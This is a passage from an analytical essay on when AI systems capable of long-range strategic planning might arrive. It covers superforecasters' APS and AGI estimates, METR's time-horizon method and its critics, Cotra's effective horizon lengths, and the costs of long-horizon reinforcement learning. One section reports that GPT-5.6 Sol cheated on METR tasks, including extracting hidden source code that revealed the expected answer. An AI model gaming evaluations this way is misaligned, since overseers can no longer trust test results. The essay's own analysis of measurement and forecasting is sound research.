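P(APS feasible and no AGI) ≥ P(APS feasible) − P(AGI exists) = 80% − 40% = 40%.

If there were a hundred equally likely futures, APS systems would be feasible by 2070 in eighty of them, and AGI would exist by then in forty. The other sixty would have no AGI. APS systems would be feasible in at least forty of those sixty, and possibly in all of them, because at most forty of the eighty futures with feasible APS systems could also have AGI. So even if AGI hasn't arrived by 2070, the chance that APS systems are feasible is at least two in three.

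The figure for 2100 makes this stranger. An 80 percent chance that APS systems are feasible by 2070 and a 60 percent chance that AGI exists by 2100 imply at least a 20 percent chance that the first happens and the second doesn't. In that case, people would spend at least thirty years able to build machines that outperform the best humans at something like hacking or military strategy, and that can predict what gaining power would let them do, without anyone having AGI.

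Long-range planners lie somewhere between the two milestones. If AGI means a program for every job, then

P(AGI exists) ≤ P(strategic planners feasible) ≤ P(APS feasible),

which puts strategic planners between 40 and 80 percent by 2070. The exercise can't narrow this further, because Good Judgment didn't ask how far ahead the systems would plan. The forty points between the two figures could all belong to programs that finish their work in an afternoon.

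It isn't clear that any one person held this combination of views, because the median answers to two questions can come from different people. The medians can also differ when most forecasters see no gap. If one forecaster gives both milestones 90 percent, another gives both 30 percent, and a third gives APS systems 80 percent and AGI 40 percent, the medians are 80 and 40 percent, though only the third forecaster sees a gap. Good Judgment's medians don't combine as one person's probabilities would. Multiplying the group's medians for the six premises gives about 0.2 percent, but its median for all six being true was 1 percent.

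Beckstead may have thought APS systems were more likely than AGI by 2070. He gave AGI 20 percent by 2043 and 60 percent by 2100, and said the probability per year fell gradually to about half its starting level by the end of the century. That implies about 41 percent by 2070. He also called Carlsmith's estimates "pretty reasonable", and they included 65 percent for APS systems by 2070. If he accepted that figure, the gap between his two estimates was about 24 percentage points.

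The two questions also differ in a way unrelated to planning, because the superforecasters estimated whether APS systems would be possible and affordable to build, but whether AGI would actually exist. Someone who thought the two kinds of system were technically identical could still answer 80 and 40 percent if she expected developers to build them in only half of the futures where they could. But the group gave a 90 percent chance of strong incentives to build APS systems once they were feasible, so weak incentives could explain only about 8 points of the 40-point gap. Laws might stop developers despite the incentives, and a system that becomes feasible in 2068 might not exist until 2072, but such cases would have to be common to explain the rest.

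The rest of the gap has to come from the definitions. Carlsmith agreed that the two numbers are compatible because the thresholds differ, but he left open whether the differences justify such a large gap. His doubt is fair if AGI only means broad ability. The gap is easier to defend if the superforecasters had in mind something like Beckstead's definition, which counts AI as AGI only once it transforms the economy. They may well have, because the Future Fund started the project before Open Philanthropy took it over, and the questions about AGI by 2043, AGI by 2100 and loss of control closely match the ones in Beckstead's contest.

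Forecasters also had trouble with the definition of an APS system. Lifland wanted a clearer account of strategic awareness, Thorstad asked how broad that awareness had to be, and the anonymous computer scientist hesitated over the whole definition. One superforecaster answered every question twice, once for each of two meanings of strategic awareness. The two answers about feasibility by 2070 averaged 91.5 percent. Since neither could exceed 100 percent, both were at least 83 percent, and the choice of meaning changed the forecaster's estimate by at most 17 points.

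The choice of definition could easily move another forecaster's date further. The Alignment Newsletter describes a strategically aware system as one that "models the effects of gaining and maintaining power" over people and the real world. This omits Carlsmith's requirements that the models be accurate and that the system use them in planning. A forecaster who relied on the newsletter might therefore think that chatbots already met the condition and consider only the other two properties. A forecaster who used Carlsmith's wording would still have to estimate when systems will act on what they know.

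## Measuring how long a task an AI system can carry out

Forecasters can ask how long a task AI can do as well as people, instead of when AI will match people. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo (2023) calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each one. This time limit doesn't apply to the AI, which can take as long as it needs.

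Richard Ngo's framework replaces a single AGI milestone with a series based on task length. A one-second AGI would recognize objects and answer trivia questions. A one-hour AGI would pass exams, diagnose patients and write short articles. A one-day AGI would negotiate business deals and run scientific experiments, and a one-month AGI would found startups and supervise large projects. Ngo thought a one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, because people can almost always split longer projects into parts. In 2023 he considered the best systems one-second AGIs that were close to becoming one-minute AGIs and a couple of years from becoming one-hour AGIs.

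On this scale, human-level language AI would fall at roughly one hour, and strategic planners between one month and one year. Ngo thought it more likely than not that by the end of 2025 AI would beat any human, across many fields, at writing effective multi-step plans, but he expected the best humans to remain better at sticking to a plan over several days.

One commenter objected that two tasks that each take a person a month can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. Summarizing a 10,000-page book might soon be easy, but original research on a new kind of laser sensor might need new algorithms. Ngo agreed that AI wouldn't master all one-month tasks at once, but he expected it to master them closer together in time than people would otherwise guess. Testing this prediction requires timing people on a large set of tasks.

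### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, has been running a narrower version of that test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take to do tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a system with a one-hour horizon isn't a one-hour AGI in Ngo's sense.

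To measure a task's length, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the AI and times them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. If METR has no usable human time for a task, an expert estimates one. The suite that METR used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks, from one-second questions to jobs of more than 20 hours.

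METR then puts the model in a scaffold and runs it on each task, usually six to eight times. A program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail, and human reviewers check suspicious passes for cheating.

The last step is to fit a curve to each model's results. Alexander Barry sets out the statistics in a March note for METR (2026). The chance of success on a task of length t is

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β).

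The software picks the values of h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The other number, β, describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the chance to 80 percent and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

A model with a four-hour 50% horizon has an 80% horizon of one hour if β is 1, but only 24 minutes if β is 0.6, which is roughly what Barry's figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 imply.

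A model with a two-hour horizon is expected to succeed at about half of two-hour tasks, but its chances vary from task to task. METR found that GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and AI agents are typically several times faster at the tasks they complete.

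### From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

The first five rows of the table come from the enlarged suite that METR (2026) introduced in January.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% range | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | Before the March 2026 correction |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min | Before the correction |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | Before the correction |
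| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | Before the correction |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | Before the correction |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | Often a factor of two either way | After the correction |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Not robust, according to METR |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a working week | – | New suite, reported second-hand |

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had been penalizing steep curves, and removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Earlier figures for the strongest models, such as Opus 4.5, are therefore probably somewhat high.

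By May, the suite's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the models' limits. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. No task was longer than 30 hours, so there was little data for estimating the task length at which a very strong model's chance of success would fall to one half.

METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

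METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and its full title describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

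METR originally estimated that the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. On its enlarged task suite, it estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) used data available in October to calculate almost the same pace since 2023, a doubling every 129 days. In 2023, Ngo had offered "a very rough ballpark" of a tenfold increase every year and a half, or a doubling every five and a half months. Growth on METR's tasks has since been somewhat faster.

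Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task suite in January, its estimate for GPT-4 fell by 35 percent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, though neither model had changed. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days.

### How small errors add up

It may seem odd that a model can do an eight-hour task but not a 16-hour one, since the longer task might just be two shorter ones in a row. The simplest explanation is that errors accumulate. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, the errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of success is then p multiplied by itself n times, and setting that to one half gives

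n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p.

An agent that is 99 percent reliable at each step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps in a row without failing. At 99.9 percent, it has the same chance of completing about 693. If each step represents three minutes of human work, the length of task it can complete half the time rises from about three and a half hours to about 35 hours. On a test of single steps, its score would rise by only 0.9 percentage points.

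Someone who runs a business for two years might make 10,000 decisions, and by the same formula would have to get 99.993 percent of them right for an even chance of making no mistakes. Nobody is that reliable. People manage two-year projects because most mistakes don't ruin the project, and because they notice and repair many of the rest. An agent that makes an error in 1 percent of its steps but catches nine out of ten in time has an even chance of getting through about 693 steps, the same as an agent that makes an error in 0.1 percent of its steps and catches none. Luna's lost attendance policy was an error that went uncaught for months.

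Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to METR's data without counting steps. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need for the task. The agent's half-life is then METR's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

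On this model, the horizon at any success rate follows from the 50% horizon:

horizon at success rate q = 50% horizon × (ln q ÷ ln 0.5).

The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about 1/69 of it, and the 99.9% horizon about 1/693 of it. Ord calculated that, with horizons doubling every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon.

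### Testing the constant failure rate

Ord's model did well at first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, for which the model implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, a difference within the margin of error.

The constant-hazard model fits the strongest AI systems much less well. For Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on METR's original suite, it predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. Ord later remarked in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that Opus 4.5 had a great 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. The mismatch is clearer for Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon of 12 hours implies an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, while the 80% horizon in Barry's analysis works out to about 70 minutes.

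Part of the gap comes from METR's curve, which assumes that a strong model almost never fails a very short task. Real models occasionally do, and fitting those failures flattens the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change only improved the model's results.

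The rest of the gap suggests that the failure rate isn't constant. Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a curve that can be written as

P(success) = 0.5^((t ÷ h)^k).

Ord's model is the case where k is 1, and a k below 1 means that agents fail less per minute on longer tasks. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, with values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. For the people METR had timed, k was about 0.37. Ord accepted the result in February 2026, withdrew his constant-rate model, and put the typical k for AI at about 0.6.

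The table shows what these curves imply for an agent or person with the same 50% horizon. METR's curve uses the value of β that makes it as steep at the 50% point as Hamilton's curve with k = 0.6.

| Curve | Task a tenth as long | Task 10 times as long | Task 100 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate (k = 1) | 93% | 0.1% | Practically zero |
| Hamilton's curve, typical AI (k = 0.6) | 84% | 6% | About 1 in 60,000 |
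| METR's curve (β = 0.83) | 87% | 13% | 2% |
| Hamilton's curve, people (k = 0.37) | 74% | 20% | 2% |

For a model with a horizon of one working week, a task 100 times as long is about two years' work. The model's chance of completing it would be 1 in 60,000 on one curve and 1 in 50 on another, if either curve held for tasks that long. We can't tell from the data which curve to use, because Hamilton's fitted seven models better and METR's fitted seven others better. The curves also differ at very high reliability. Ord noted that Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's.

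Hamilton suggests that agents' failure rate falls as they work on a task, and that people's falls even more. This would make long plans more feasible, but METR's data are weak evidence for it. They record whether an attempt succeeded but not when it failed, so the falling failure rate is inferred from comparing short tasks with long ones. Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if the failure rate stayed constant within each task. A mixture of more and less able people could also produce this pattern in the human figures.

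Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that when METR ran a model on the same task several times, all the attempts had the same result in 83 percent of cases. A simple curve that treats the attempts as independent would predict about 60 percent. If random slips caused most failures, a model that failed a task once would often pass on another try. The repeated failures suggest that many tasks contain something the model can't do at all, and that making each step a little more reliable wouldn't fix this.

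### The statistical criticism of October 2026

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, also questioned whether equal jumps on METR's chart mean equal progress. METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

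Difficulty rose steadily with the time a task takes humans over most of the range, but it hardly rose between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The curves from this analysis also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's did. Most of that improvement was for systems from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of two to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the different methods gave nearly the same results.

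Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They also scored each system's ability without using human time, and after rescaling, the scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly. METR's chart may therefore track ability at software tasks well even where its units of minutes and hours are misleading. But nobody knows whether the steady relationship continues beyond 30 hours. Another flat or steep stretch could make the step from a week to a year much easier or much harder than the chart suggests.

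Other criticisms concern how little data there is. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, pointed out that the best models had spent that year moving through the range from one to four hours, where METR had only 14 tasks. METR has since added more, but it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer in its January suite. It estimated the rest. Barry calculates that 80 percent of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest tasks are more likely to be overestimates, and allowing for this might cut the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40 percent. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public also cuts it by 40 percent, mainly because of the model's high scores on four machine-learning research tasks. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.)

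*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues, by contrast, that METR's method underestimates AI because it holds AI to a fixed success rate, while people also fail at long tasks. In Ord's reading of METR's original data, people succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half and a little over 20 percent of the time at 12-hour tasks. By that standard, Opus 4.6 was already doing better than METR's contractors. The comparison favors the AI, though, because the contractors often failed for reasons unrelated to how hard the task was.

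Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, defends the trend more strongly than any single estimate in a January post for METR (2026). He wrote that he had "no idea" whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was three and a half hours or six and a half. But the tasks vary in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even large errors in individual times barely change the estimated doubling time. This is a fair defence of the slope up to early 2026, but it gives little support for extending the trend to tasks longer than any in the suite.

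### Why a long time horizon is not long-range planning

A time horizon measures working time, but a strategic planner has to cope with delay. METR excludes jobs like the two thousand unrelated letters, and would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task in the suite is to debug a complex system in which each repair exposes a new problem. This does require some coherence, because the agent has to remember what it has tried.

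A coding agent finds out within minutes whether a repair worked. It can run the program again and usually undo a mistake. A new shop owner who signs the wrong lease, by contrast, may not find out for a year and can't undo the choice. Agents also work several times faster than people, so even a task that takes a person a week may take an agent only a day or two, and none of its decisions takes months to show a result. A coding agent could therefore pass every task in the suite by responding well to what it has just seen.

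The tasks also leave out most of what makes strategy difficult. Each has a clear goal and is scored by a program, and Ord notes that they involve no other agents and only loose limits on resources. A plan to enter a market or win an election has to work against people trying to defeat it. METR says that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic test. Simulated businesses test strategy more closely.

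Horizons can be far shorter outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a version of the method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. Horizons for operating a computer this way were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because the models had trouble seeing what was on the screen. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The human times used to measure task length also come from people new to the project, and an experienced employee may do in an hour what takes a new hire a day.

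The November update also tried to test judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The article attributes much of the progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. Both difficulties usually arise with a two-year plan.

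Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between tests and work is growing even within research and software. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that the length of real tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. These tasks may also be unrepresentative, because staff choose what to give AI, but they are closer than tests to the messy conditions in which a long plan has to succeed.

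It isn't clear what measuring a horizon of months or years would mean. Most human projects of that length involve other people, and METR's January suite had no tasks in which the agent and a person responded to each other. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could replace someone on a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or that it could do the whole project alone. He says there is "no right answer" under the present method. The difference matters a great deal for strategic planning, because a manager who checked the work every week would catch many of the mistakes that an AI working alone would have to notice itself.

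## Why long tasks could be slower to learn

The coding agents in METR's tests find out within minutes whether a repair worked. The main technical reason for expecting strategic planners late is that training depends on the same kind of quick feedback. The argument has four steps:

1. A system learns a skill by trying it, receiving a score and adjusting.
2. The score for a long plan comes only once the plan has played out, so the system receives few scores.
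3. Each score costs more, because the system has to run for the whole length of the plan to earn it.
4. Learning to plan over years therefore takes far more computing power, or far more time, than learning to write a good paragraph.

Anyone who accepts all four steps should expect human-level language AI first and strategic planners later. How much later depends on how steeply the amount of training needed rises with the length of the plan, and on whether developers can find quicker feedback.

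### Cotra's effective horizon length

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, put numbers on this argument. She asked how much computation it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train a model that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did once many copies of it were running. In the part of her estimate that includes the length of tasks, the answer is

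training computation = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the computation the model does per "subjective second", the time it needs to process as much as a person takes in during one second (three or four words, for a language model). Her central estimate of F was 10^16 FLOP (basic arithmetic operations), about ten times her figure for the human brain. P is the number of adjustable parameters, and K × P^α is the number of examples needed to train a model of that size. H is the effective horizon length, the average amount of experience the model needs before it's clear whether a small change to it helped or hurt.

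Because the formula multiplies these terms, a horizon a thousand times longer requires a thousand times more compute. Each example takes 10^16 FLOP at a horizon of one second, but about 3 × 10^23 FLOP at a horizon of one year, which is roughly as much as it took to train GPT-3.

The effective horizon can be much shorter than the task. Cotra describes a model that learns to answer customer-service calls from general text, then from transcripts, then from ratings of its own calls. She expected the horizon to be much shorter than the few minutes a call lasts, because much of what the model learns is how to write sensible English, and the right reply seldom depends on how the call will end. She thought models trained this way could automate or greatly speed up more than 5 percent of paid work. The horizon can also be longer than the task if results depend mostly on luck, because the model then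 needs many attempts to tell a good change from a bad one.

She took very long horizons seriously because a transformative model might have to copy human abilities that evolved through natural selection, where each generation's results took years to appear. H was her biggest source of uncertainty, with plausible values from one second to several years. *Grokking bioanchors*, a guide to her report by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, gives the three bands she divided H's range into.

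| Band | Effective horizon, in subjective time | Central estimate of training computation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 FLOP | 15% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 FLOP | 20% |

She gave the other 35 percent to estimates based on evolution, a human lifetime and the size of the genome, and to the possibility that all her estimates were too low. Her overall median was about 2050.

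The choice of band moved that date by about a decade. One reader who put all the weight on the short band, and changed a few other inputs, got a median of 2041. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 blog retrospective, says Cotra expected effective computing power, which counts both hardware and better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, getting from the centre of the short band to the centre of the long one takes nine years. The retrospective puts actual growth at 10.7-fold a year, mainly because algorithms improved much faster than she had assumed. At the faster rate, the same step takes just under five years.

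Astral Codex Ten concludes that the horizon hardly matters, because dropping every estimate except the one for horizons of hours to days barely changes the median. That is a fair point about the date of transformative AI. But if language AI needs only short-horizon training and strategic planners need long-horizon training, those five to nine years separate their arrivals.

### What Cotra changed her mind about

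In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040, partly because she now expected training to need shorter horizons. She had previously thought that a transformative model would have to do almost everything remote workers do, including learning difficult new skills quickly. Teaching a model to learn requires long examples, because each example is a course of study, such as mastering a hard video game or a new kind of mathematics. This had raised her median horizon to several hours. By 2022 she thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, and that coding models trained mostly on short horizons could do it. She also gave more weight to simply scaling up language models, whose effective horizon is about one second.

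She wrote that she had seen little evidence that long-horizon learning was cheap, and she still expected systems that learn new skills efficiently to arrive after coding models had sped up AI research. But the speed-up could make the wait short. In her example, a field that needs ten years to build an AI scientist needs only one if AI developers make it ten times faster. AI strategic planners might likewise cost far more to train than language models and still follow them within a year or two.

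Progress then exceeded her expectations again. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she recalls forecasting that the best 50% time horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of exceeding 40 hours. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours early that year, and the second-hand report of a working week for GPT-6 Astra is close to her 40-hour figure.

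These time horizons measure what a finished model can do, whereas Cotra's effective horizon concerns how the model learned to do it. Astral Codex Ten treats the two as the same when it argues that METR's results rule out the short band because models have long been able to do tasks that take a few seconds. If a model can do a day's work after training mostly on short examples, that is evidence for the short band.

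### From one minute to one month

Suppose a developer trains an agent on episodes, or complete attempts at a task, that last one minute each. The developer now wants episodes of one working month, which METR counts as 167 hours. That is 10,020 minutes, so the same number of episodes costs about 10,000 times as much. If the computing power available for training grows fivefold a year, the developer has to wait

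ln 10,020 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 5.7 years.

| Yearly growth | Wait for one-month episodes | Wait for two-year episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold (recent growth in computing power alone) | 7.2 years | 9.7 years |
| Fivefold | 5.7 years | 7.7 years |
| 10.7-fold (recent growth including better algorithms) | 3.9 years | 5.2 years |

Most of the wait comes from getting to a month. Making the episodes another 24 times longer adds only about 1.3 to 2.5 years.

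Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimated a similar wait without using training costs. The safety research group extended the trend in METR's results, with task length doubling every 170 days, and projected that AI would do month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability in about four years. It had little confidence in extrapolating that far, partly because growth in computing power might slow towards the end of the period.

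A month-long episode could easily teach the model less than a one-minute episode, but the worked example assumes it teaches as much.

### Which decision was to blame

If Luna's shop closes next year, the cause might be the lease, the surplus candles, the late employee or the neighbourhood. Researchers call the problem of identifying the cause "credit assignment". A simple reinforcement-learning method makes every action in a successful episode a little more likely and every action in a failed one a little less likely, without working out which actions mattered. Over many episodes, good actions appear more often among the successes, and coincidences average out. Longer episodes contain more actions, so they have more coincidences to average out.

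Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, worked out how much this costs in a simplified case. If the algorithm spreads credit for each reward over about h earlier actions, the noise in each adjustment to the model is approximately

noise = A + B × (h + 1/h − 2),

where A comes from the task itself and B from credit that went to the wrong actions. When h is 1, the second part vanishes. To cancel out twice as much noise, the algorithm needs twice as much experience. The experience required should therefore be a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to h.

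Researchers at OpenAI tested whether longer tasks are slower to learn, using handwritten digits. A model named one digit after another and got a point immediately for each correct answer. The researchers then made the algorithm behave as if there were no record of which answer had earned the point, with horizon lengths (h) from 1 to 256. The number of digits the model needed to reach 99 percent accuracy rose almost linearly with h, though the fit was worse for short horizons and large models.

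If the fixed amount equals what 1,000 minutes of horizon would add, going from one minute to one month multiplies the total by 11 instead of 10,000, and the wait in the worked example falls from almost six years to a year and a half. Hilton and colleagues said it was unclear whether the fixed amount ever becomes negligible in realistic tasks. Cotra's formula leaves it out, so the formula may overstate how much the total grows with horizon length.

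The experiment also left out much of what makes long plans hard. The model's answers didn't affect which digits it saw next, whereas a shopkeeper's choice of lease determines which customers she meets. She also signs the lease only once. If a hundred times as many other decisions affect the shop's profit, it takes about a hundred times as many shops to isolate the effect of the lease, and each shop takes longer to run. The amount of training needed to learn about rare decisions can therefore grow faster than the length of the plan.

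Extrapolating scaling trends from games to running companies can't settle whether long tasks are slower to learn. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds regular trends in some settings but argues that no such laws exist for arbitrary reinforcement-learning environments.

### Ten thousand shops

More computing power doesn't help if the feedback comes from the real world. A program can play Go against itself millions of times because a computer can apply the rules exactly and very fast. Nobody has an exact simulator for founding a company, leading a political campaign or fighting a war. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, points out in *Beyond The Last Horizon* that an AI in a data centre can't practise these tasks a billion times a day.

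A rich developer could open 10,000 real shops at once. Luna's shop lost $40,000 in five months, so 10,000 shops that did equally badly would lose $400 million, which the largest AI companies could afford. But the developer would have to wait five months for the results. Training makes many small adjustments in succession, each based on what the latest version of the model did, so a thousand adjustments at five months each would take more than 400 years.

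Language models can play the customers, suppliers and rivals in a simulated shop, so an agent can train without waiting for real-world results. But it learns what works on simulated customers, and may do badly with real ones who behave differently.

The best reply is that people don't get a thousand tries either. Some founders succeed with their first company, using what they learned at school, in other jobs and from books. AI Futures Project adds that evolution prepared people for long pursuits, and that people learn from far fewer examples than neural networks do. Hilton and colleagues estimated that a person would need 50 to 500 hours of play to match a very large network trained on five billion interactions at the video game Dota 2, or 100 to 1,000 times less experience. But they trained their networks from scratch, and expected the difference to be smaller for pretrained models.

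A model that can transfer what it knows from shorter tasks may need only a few long examples, or none. AI Futures Project guessed in 2025 that about 90 percent of training went into predicting text, 9 percent into simple coding problems and short essays, and 1 percent into everything else. If that's roughly right, models reached time horizons of an hour or more mostly by training on much shorter tasks.

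### Learning on the job

Even a well-trained planner meets situations its training didn't cover. The owner of a new shop learns over two years which supplier lies about delivery dates and what the neighbours will buy. Dwarkesh Patel argues in an essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast that language models can't yet learn this way, and that this is a large part of why they are hard to use as workers. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools to tidy up transcripts, choose clips to post and help him write essays. These are short, self-contained language tasks, which ought to suit the models. But the models don't learn from corrections to one transcript before starting the next, as a human editor would. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, has made the same complaint about agents.

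Patel's objection is separate from the argument about cost. A developer could pay for any number of month-long episodes and still produce a model that stops learning once it is released. The two arguments overlap in Cotra's work, because learning a new skill quickly was her main example of something that might need long-horizon training. She said in 2022 that she would count it as progress if a model trained on many video games could learn to play an unfamiliar one decently within a few hours.

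Developers usually address this by keeping the memory outside the model, in files that the scaffold stores and retrieves. Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold, and that the scaffold is often what limits an agent. For facts such as a supplier's habits, a file may be enough. Files work less well for judgment, which is hard to write down, and they help only if the agent looks in the right place, which Luna failed to do with its attendance policy.

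### Dividing the project and grading the steps

People rarely carry out a twenty-year plan as one task. AI Futures Project uses the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who built Facebook in stages by programming a website, raising money and hiring staff, perhaps with only a vague idea of where it would lead. He got feedback at each stage. On this view, an agent needs ordinary skills and the ability to combine them. Once it has these, going from one-year tasks to many-year tasks should be easier than going from one-second tasks to day-long ones. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that if the average employee leaves an AI laboratory within a year, a chain of workers with short horizons can evidently do valuable work.

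That example is less helpful for strategy. In a company where employees come and go, managers decide what the parts of a project should be and whether they still fit together. A planner has to make these decisions itself, and it can finish every part successfully and find out two years later that it chose the wrong parts. Dividing a project shortens each piece of work but not the delay before anyone knows whether the plan was good.

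Long episodes with a single final score are also hard to learn from because small errors add up. If any mistake is fatal, an agent that gets 95 percent of its steps right completes a 100-step task only 0.6 percent of the time. Nearly all its attempts score zero, so it learns almost nothing from them. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) trains agents on tasks that give a reward of one or zero only at the end, and adjusts the number of turns to the agent's current ability. The agent practises on episodes it can sometimes finish, and the episodes get longer as it improves.

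The other common solution is to grade the steps. Chen and colleagues found across the research they surveyed that developers learn less from a single pass or fail as tasks get longer, so they create extra signals along the way, for example by using a second model to score each step. Businesses do something similar when they watch weekly sales instead of waiting for the annual accounts.

Grading individual steps works if the grader can recognize a good one. It can check a line of a proof or run a piece of code, but it can only give an opinion on whether to sign a ten-year lease. The agent then learns to make choices that the grader rates highly, whether or not they are good. Chen and colleagues warn that researchers may build the same assumptions about progress into both the training signals and the tests. An agent could then seem to be getting better at strategy when it is only getting better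 at satisfying those assumptions.

### Too expensive, or too hard to grade

If the computing power needed per episode rose in proportion to episode length, and the number of episodes stayed fixed, time horizons could grow no faster than effective computing power. By METR's estimates, time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is about sevenfold growth a year, and every 89 days since 2024, which is about seventeenfold. Computing power grew 3.6-fold a year, or 10.7-fold after accounting for better algorithms. The larger figure could support the slower of METR's two rates but not the faster, and only if developers had used the entire gain for longer episodes rather than larger models or more varied tasks.

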